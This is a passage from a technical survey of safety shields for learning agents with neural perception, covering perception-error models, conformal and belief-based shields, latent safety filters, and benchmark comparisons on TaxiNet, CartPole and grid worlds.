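and other misreadings that lead to a right turn raise the risk to about 9.5% in a single step. This calculation treats errors in position and heading as independent, as Păsăreanu and colleagues do to simplify the model.

The table's size depends on the number of abstract states, not on the size of the network or the complexity of the camera. Checking a property over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The method therefore works for networks far too large for direct verification, but it yields a probability rather than a proof.

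It also assumes, as Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly, that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the first assumption matters. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of both would give an accuracy of about 73%, which understates accuracy in bright conditions and overstates it in dark ones.

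Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each condition. They can then bound the probability of an error for a fixed sequence of conditions, such as bright followed by dark, or for any order in which the conditions might occur. But an expert has to list the conditions in advance and supply images for each, and the bound does not apply to conditions missing from the list, such as snow.

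Rare errors are another weakness. The network did not classify any of the 2,101 images of a plane heading left as "right", so the model treats this error as impossible. The data show only, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 0.14%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 images of a plane heading left would be about 76%. A zero in the table can therefore mean that the model lacks a transition that can actually happen, as it can when an engineer builds the model of the dynamics from samples. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the overall risk, but they ignored transitions that did not occur in the data. They could not extend this analysis beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

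An added check makes the system safer by detecting patterns of activity inside the network that are associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after several failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed. Among these, the network classified a right heading as left in 4.8% of cases, compared with 10.7% without the check, which halves the risk in the centre-line example to about 4.7%.

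In the model, each new image passes or fails independently of the last, so with a limit of ten attempts, the probability that all of them fail is 0.179^10, or about one in 30 million. But glare from a low sun could spoil all ten images, because they show the same scene in the same light. For the same reason, misreadings can persist from one control step to the next, although the model treats each error as independent.

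Peper and colleagues replace the error rates with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use for transition probabilities. They call the result a statistically sound abstraction, meaning that the model includes the true system's behaviour with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The data then give 95% confidence that the system behaves safely with at least the probability that the model checker computes.

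This precision adds to the state explosion because the model has to track the true state and the estimate together. For the MountainCar task, Peper and colleagues use 37 × 29 = 1,073 cells for position and velocity. Adding eleven intervals for the error in the estimated position increases this to 11,803 combinations. Their algorithm finds the successors of each combination by testing the controller only at the corners of the cell. The controller is a neural network and might output a different action in the middle of the cell, so the model could miss a transition that the real system can make.

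When the system moves to a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new data there and compute, for each abstract state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. They propose the median over all states as an overall score, because the minimum is unreliable when some states have little data. But even if the median is 99%, the intervals could be wrong for almost half the states, including all those close to danger. Their theorem for new environments applies to the strictest version of the method and does not justify relying on the median.

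### Learned latent states

In all these methods, engineers choose the state variables, such as position and heading. A world model instead learns its own representation of the state. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the usual structure, in which an encoder turns each camera image and a prediction from the previous step into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second component predicts the next latent state for each possible action.

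*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a world model as a shield. Before each action, the shield simulates m possible futures of n steps each. A cost predictor trained on safety labels from the environment estimates which futures contain a violation. If too many do, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes control.

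They prove that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ, under two conditions:

- The number of simulated futures m is at least (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).
- In every state, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution over next states and the learned one is at most ε²/(2n²). This divergence measures how much two distributions differ.

The second condition ensures that the learned model's probability for any event is off by at most ε/(2n) per step. Over n steps, these errors add up to at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for sampling error. For 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the program needs 738 simulated futures, and the divergence must not exceed 0.0000125 in any state.

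Simulating 738 futures is feasible, but checking the divergence requires the true dynamics, which the method is meant to work without. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the condition is strong and may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the entire state space. They suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states might be enough, but those include the dangerous states that a shield is meant to keep the agent out of. For agents that see only images, the theory also assumes that the latent state retains all the information about the true state in past images and actions.

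They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. In the simplest task, three versions of the method averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations over a million frames of training, while a comparable agent that learned from penalties alone had 24,996. In a harder task, the shielded agents had about 30,000 violations in 1.5 million frames, and the penalty-only agent had 52,157. Some of the violations occurred because the world model was still being trained during these runs, whereas a classical shield is built before the agent starts acting.

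Other researchers learn latent MDPs with a finite number of states, to which the classical shield computation applies directly. Bisimulation bounds relax the requirement that all concrete states in a group behave identically. They limit how far the latent model's predictions can differ from the real system's behaviour, given the model's errors in labels and transitions. Engineers can estimate the average error over the states one policy visits, but this is not enough for a shield that must work with any policy. An average transition error of 0.1% may mean the model is completely wrong in one state out of a thousand, and another policy might visit that state all the time.

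Latent safety filters apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the latent states of a world model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the equation. Let l(z) be the safety margin of latent state z, with negative values for failures, and let z′ be the state predicted after action a. The value of z is

V(z) = min { l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

If V(z) is negative, the system will fail whatever it does. This is a numerical version of the backward search, with one predicted outcome per action instead of a set. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm only approximates V on the world model, and the margin l is a classifier trained on images labelled as failures. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that if the algorithm learns only from the safety policy's actions, its values are inaccurate for the actions that the ordinary policy proposes. A filter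 that makes small corrections to those actions needs accurate values for them.

### Who checks that "safe" means safe

The training data, not a check at run time, links a latent label to the physical world. In Safety Gym, the labels are correct by construction because they come from the simulator's own positions for the robot and the hazards. For a real robot, a person or another sensor has to identify the failures. The classifier then extends these labels to new latent states, and the value function extends them to the moments before a failure. If the classifier labels a dangerous state as safe, even a value function that solves its equation perfectly would preserve the mistake. In *AnySafe*, even the specification depends on the encoder, because an image defines what the robot must avoid.

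The encoder can also make different states look the same. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites results showing that an encoder trained to predict the next latent state can predict it perfectly while discarding all the unstable parts of a system's motion. It might, for example, omit the tilt of a pole that is about to fall. Two images that clearly differ in tilt would then produce the same latent state, and no filter that relies on it could tell them apart.

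The same paper compares three ways of adding safety information. A classifier on top of an existing world model is the simplest, but it cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. Including the safety labels in the world model's own training makes the encoder more likely to retain the relevant details. The third option is a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The last two still depend on examples of failure, so they may miss hazards absent from the data.

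An independent check has to use measurements from outside the learned system. For instance, an engineer could place a robot at measured distances from various obstacles and count how often the filter outputs "safe" when the distance is below the limit. This would produce a confusion matrix for the latent label, valid only for conditions like those in the test.

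## Shields that allow for perception errors

A shield that looks up one cell from one estimate works only as long as the estimate is right. A small error rate offers little comfort, because an agent makes many decisions in a run. If a network misses an obstacle in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in 100 frames is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A miss causes a violation only if the shield allows an action that is dangerous in the true state and the agent takes it. Researchers have therefore designed shields that check each action against several possible states instead of only the state the network predicts.

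### How risks add up over a run

Risk accumulates even with perfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues proved that if a shield limits the risk of each action to λ, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. If λ is 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 steps.

The bound assumes that the shield allows at least one action at the start and that the run never reaches a stuck state, meaning a state that is not unsafe but in which the shield blocks every action. The bound follows because an action's risk includes the chance that the next state is unsafe, so an allowed action avoids an unsafe next state with probability at least 1 − λ. Since there are no stuck states, the shield also allows an action in the new state, and the argument repeats. No better bound holds in general, because the risk equals the bound in a model with one safe state and one action that fails with probability λ.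 Looking further ahead may make a particular system safer, but it does not improve the bound.

Stuck states are hard to rule out. Suppose a shield looks five steps beyond each action, and a one-way corridor ends in a pit six steps from its entrance. The shield lets the agent step into the entrance, because the agent can't reach the pit within five more steps. It then blocks the only way forward, which leads to a state five steps from the pit. Scarbro and colleagues show that there is no general limit on the probability of getting stuck. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues avoids stuck states by always allowing the safest action, but it gives no comparable bound on the probability of failure, since even the safest action may be almost certain to fail. If an aircraft can stop on the taxiway and hand over to a human, getting stuck delays it without making it less safe, but a drone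 in flight may not be able to stop and hand over.

Perception errors and model errors add to the risk. For each step, let

- λ be the limit on risk that the shield enforces in its model,
- η be the most by which the model understates the real probability that an allowed action leads straight to an unsafe state,
- α be the probability that the agent takes an action the shield would have blocked if it had received the true state.

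Suppose that the run starts safely and that a stuck agent can stop without harm. The agent can then enter an unsafe state in only two ways: after an action that the shield should have blocked, which has a probability of at most α, or by bad luck after a correctly allowed action, which has a probability of at most λ + η. Over n steps,

P(violation) ≤ n · (α + λ + η).

The misses do not have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. But α must be the error rate in operation, which may differ from the rate on test images.

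To keep the total below 1% over 100 steps, with an equal share for each term, an engineer has to keep each term below about one in 30,000. Showing this for perception with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 independent test images with no relevant errors.

### Tracking every possible state

The strictest way to handle perception errors is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state the agent could be in. In 2023, Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning. It tracks the belief support, the set of all states consistent with the agent's past actions and observations. After action a and observation z, the new set contains every state that

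- can follow some state in the old set under a, and
- can produce z.

Suppose the hot-water tank's level is 93 litres, its valve is closed, and the network's reading may be off by one litre in either direction. A second later, the level is 92 or 93. The network's reading is 93, so the level could be 92, 93 or 94 based on the reading alone, but the history rules out 94. The set of possible levels is therefore {92, 93}, and the shield allows the agent to open the valve. Without the history, the shield would have to block this action, because opening the valve is unsafe at 94.

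Synthesis solves the usual safety game on these sets instead of single states, and a set counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning set.

The guarantee has two versions. If the specification only requires the agent to avoid unsafe states, the probability of entering one is zero, provided the model includes every real transition. If the agent must also reach a goal, it does so with probability one as long as it keeps trying every allowed action, but there is no limit on how long this takes. This version requires the model to contain exactly the real transitions, because a route to the goal that relies on an invented transition might not exist in reality. Both versions also need a correct list of the observations that each state can produce.

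As in a classical shield, the transition probabilities do not matter. An engineer needs to know that a robot's wheels may slip, but not how often.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with limited sensing. Over 5,000 training episodes, an agent without a shield committed 3,153 violations on average, and another 1,023 after training. The shielded agent committed none. Giving an agent the set of possible states without the shield did not make it safe, because the set summarizes the past but does not show where an action may lead. Gradually switching the shield off during training led to 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards, compared with 1,867 and 502 when the researchers switched it off suddenly.

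The shield can also let the agent gather information. In one task, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding a moving robot that it can see only when the robot is close. At one point the shield blocks two directions, and the agent scans the area, which reduces the number of places where the robot could be.

These tasks have simulated sensors whose possible outputs are known exactly. A neural network, however, can make rare errors in almost any state, and the support-based shield treats an error that happens once in a million frames the same as one that happens every second frame. If every state can produce every output, observations cannot rule out any state. If the shield's model omits the rare errors, a single one would remove the true state from the set of possible states, and the shield would then judge actions by states the agent is not in.

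### Letting the network report a set

Scarbro and colleagues accept a small error rate and have the network output a set of states instead of a single one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows in its common form:

1. Collect m calibration images that were not in the training data, each with its true state.
2. Give each image an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
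3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In operation, output every state whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The shield allows an action only if a shield for perfect perception would allow it in every state in the set.

With 825 calibration images and α = 1%, the threshold is the 818th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the 826 ranks. The set therefore contains the true state with probability at least 818/826 ≈ 99%.

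This argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration images and the new one does not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, but the images an agent records usually are not, because its actions determine where it goes.

For example, suppose 90% of the calibration images show the middle of a taxiway, where the set misses the true state 1% of the time, and 10% show the edge, where it misses 41% of the time. The average miss rate is 5%, as intended. If the agent's policy keeps it near the edge half the time, the miss rate rises to 21%, although neither the network nor the taxiway has changed.

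Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action leaves the agent able to keep its risk over the look-ahead period at or below λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. This would follow directly if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images in operation. But the calibration data determine the shield, and the shield influences which states the agent visits and therefore which images it sees. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. They leave a bound for the whole run to future work.

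Even with exchangeable images, α is an average over all decisions, including those where the shield blocks every action. If the shield allows some action for only one image in five, a 1% overall miss rate could mean a 5% miss rate among the decisions where the agent acts.

For their aircraft-taxiing study, Scarbro and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in a simulator. They placed it at random on a taxiway, recorded 5,500 camera images and set aside 825 of them for calibration. The network sorts the images into the same 15 abstract states as the TaxiNet case study. In the model, the robot carries out each steering command correctly 90% of the time. The shield looks five steps ahead and limits the risk to 10%, 20% or 30%.

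They then replaced the camera and network with measured frequencies, as in a confusion matrix, and used a model checker to compute what happens over up to 30 steps, which took at most about 1.5 seconds per property. Reducing α from 5% to 1% or 0.5% made failures rarer, but the sets grew and the agent got stuck more often. The agent completed its run more often with α = 5% than with a shield that used only the network's single estimate, but it completed fewer runs with the smaller values.

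With 15 states, the network could report 32,767 sets. The shield does not have to store them all, because it can compute the allowed actions for a set when the network first reports it.

### Bounding the belief

Scarbro and Mangal combine the history used by the support-based shield with probabilities. If an engineer knows how often the network confuses each pair of states, Bayes' rule gives a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible true state. In practice, engineers estimate the error rates from a finite number of labelled images, so the interval-POMDP shield replaces each rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval and accounts for every belief the intervals permit.

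The method starts from a shield that assumes perfect perception. It allows an action if, under every permitted belief, the probability that the original shield would allow that action in the true state is at least β.

The numbers in their worked example can describe a tank that holds either 93 or 94 litres, with nobody drawing water. Opening the valve is safe only at 93. Suppose the probability of 93 lies between 40% and 60%. The network reports "93" with a probability of 70% to 90% if this is correct, and 20% to 40% if the level is 94. After one such report, the lowest permitted probability of 93 is

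(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and the highest is 87%. With β = 60%, the shield blocks opening. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would compute 73% and allow it. Further reports of "93" raise the lower limit, which passes 95% after the sixth in a row.

With more states, computing the exact set of beliefs becomes impractical because the number of extreme cases multiplies at every step. Scarbro and Mangal enclose the set in a box that has a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. They update the box with linear programs, optimization problems in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

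1. The known transition probabilities turn the old belief into a prediction. This step is already linear.
2. Bayes' rule multiplies each predicted probability by the unknown probability of the observation. Four linear inequalities replace this product and hold for all values in the permitted ranges. For ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.9, for instance, they confine the product of 0.5 and 0.8 to between 0.39 and 0.41.
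3. Bayes' rule then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. A change of variables makes this step linear without changing the optimum.
4. For each state, one program finds the lowest possible probability and another the highest. These are the limits of the new box.

A final program finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the box, that an action is safe. Because the box contains every permitted belief, its imprecision can make the shield block more actions but never fewer.

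Scarbro and Mangal prove two guarantees. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, then given the history so far, an allowed action is one that the perfect-perception shield would also allow with a probability of at least β. The second guarantee covers a run of H steps that starts in a safe set of states. Suppose the actions that the perfect-perception shield allows keep the system in this set with a probability of at least γ per step. If all the intervals are correct with confidence 1 − δ, then with at least that confidence, the system stays in the safe set throughout with a probability of at least

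(βγ)^H.

The proof multiplies the probabilities for the individual steps, which is valid if the system cannot return to the safe set after leaving it, as in a crash. If it can return, the same argument gives only the weaker bound 1 − H(1 − β + 1 − γ).

For β = 95%, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the product is 36%. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 20 steps would require a β of about 99.95%. Tight intervals also require a lot of data. With 16 states and 16 observations, each of the 256 intervals can have a failure probability of only 0.02% if the overall confidence is to be 95%.

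This shield is less affected by a change of policy than the conformal one, because it uses a separate error rate for each state. Visiting the edge of the taxiway more often does not change the error rate at the edge. But this holds only if the abstract state includes everything that affects the errors. If the network makes more errors near one side of a cell and a new policy keeps the aircraft on that side, the cell's error rate rises.

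Persistent errors are a problem here too. If glare makes the network read 93 six times in a row when the level is 94, the shield treats the six readings as independent evidence and may allow the agent to open the valve.

### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the shields on a version of TaxiNet, two grid worlds called Obstacle and Refuel, and CartPole. In Obstacle, a robot must avoid certain squares but receives only three different observations. In Refuel, it must also avoid running out of fuel, and its observations show neither whether it has crashed nor whether any fuel is left. TaxiNet uses error rates from real perception data, and CartPole uses a network trained for the purpose. The error rates in the grid worlds are artificial.

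A trained controller proposes each action, and if the shield blocks it, the agent takes a random allowed action instead. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. The remaining runs finished safely. β was chosen to minimize failures. The "single belief" shield uses point estimates of the error rates, and "sampled beliefs" is a version of the interval method that needs less computation.

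| Benchmark | States / observations | Steps | Belief box | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 20 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle | 50 / 3 | 25 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | 15 | infeasible | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | 344 / 29 | 30 | infeasible | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | infeasible |

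The support-based shield had few failures on TaxiNet and Obstacle because it hardly let the agent act. On TaxiNet, no set of possible states was winning. The shield's 9% failure rate there is consistent with the theorem of Carr and colleagues, which assumes a correct list of possible observations. The failures may have occurred because the shield was built from point estimates, which assign zero probability to errors that never occurred in the data, while the simulation drew its error rates from intervals that allow such errors.

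The belief box reduced failures compared with a single belief, but more runs got stuck. Its advantage on TaxiNet is uncertain because, with 200 runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates overlap (20% to 32% for the belief box and 29% to 43% for a single belief). Another TaxiNet experiment varied the width of the intervals. At the best settings against adversarial error rates, the belief box failed in 27% of runs and completed 53.5% safely, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and completed 70% safely.

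In all four finite models, γ = 1, so an action correctly classified as safe never leads to a failure. The simulations also use the same transitions as the shield. λ and η in the combined bound are therefore zero, and all these failures come from perception. With β = 90%, the theorem for TaxiNet guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, while 74.5% of simulated runs avoided failure. Raising β to 95% increased the guarantee to 36%, but the share of simulated runs that avoided failure fell to 66%. Part of that drop may be chance, since each measurement has a standard error of about three percentage points.

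The best shield also depends on how much a stuck run matters. On Refuel, a shield that used only the current observation completed 97% of runs safely at a low threshold and failed in 3%, and no runs got stuck. A shield that used a single belief failed in 0.5% of runs, but 37.5% got stuck even at its most productive setting.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield on a TaxiNet model built from the simulated images of the earlier study. At a confidence level of 99.5%, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, none got stuck, but 75% failed. With the belief box, 32% failed and 46% got stuck, while with the single belief, 47% failed and 15% got stuck.

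The 75% is higher than expected from a miss rate of 5%. If misses were independent, about 64% of 20-step runs would contain at least one, and not every miss causes a failure. One likely reason is that the network reports separate sets for distance and heading. If each contains the true value 95% of the time, both may do so only 90% of the time. The agent may also have visited states where misses were more common than in the calibration data.

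### Why the sound bound does not scale

On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the belief box. The belief box therefore allows about 12 decisions a second, on a server processor and with only 16 states.

The time to compute the box grows quickly because each new state adds more linear programs and makes all the others larger. If the time to solve one program grows with the cube of its size, going from 16 states to CartPole's 82 multiplies the total time by nearly 700. Each decision would then take about a minute, but CartPole needs one every 0.02 seconds. For Refuel's 344 states, the same estimate gives about five hours per decision. These rough extrapolations are consistent with Scarbro and Mangal finding the method impractical on both benchmarks.

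The sampling version tracks 500 individual beliefs and tries 100 possible sets of error rates for each update. It ran on all four benchmarks, although a decision in Refuel still took 384 milliseconds. Scarbro and Mangal give no guarantee for it because it may miss the belief under which an action is most dangerous. Simulations from sample points may miss a transition in the same way. The sampling version is not necessarily more permissive either, since every run in Refuel got stuck at the setting in the table.

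Comparing the two versions shows roughly how pessimistic the box is. On TaxiNet, the box's lowest probability that an action is safe was typically 5 to 15 percentage points below the lowest found by sampling, and the correct value lies between the two. With β at 90% or 95%, a difference of this size can decide whether the shield allows an action.

CartPole's 82 states are also far fewer than a sound model of the pole would need. Scarbro and Mangal divide each of the four variables into three intervals, which gives 81 cells, and add one failure state. The two outer intervals for the angle extend beyond the limit of 0.21 radians, so a sound model would have to count both as unsafe. A pole near the edge of the middle interval can tip into an outer one in one step whatever the controller does, so the backward search would find no safe cell.

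Scarbro and Mangal state that their guarantees apply only to the finite models and that a continuous system needs a separate abstraction step. They suggest including the abstraction error in γ, but do not work this out for any system. The value of η in the combined bound is therefore unknown for a physical pole, even if every perception interval is correct.
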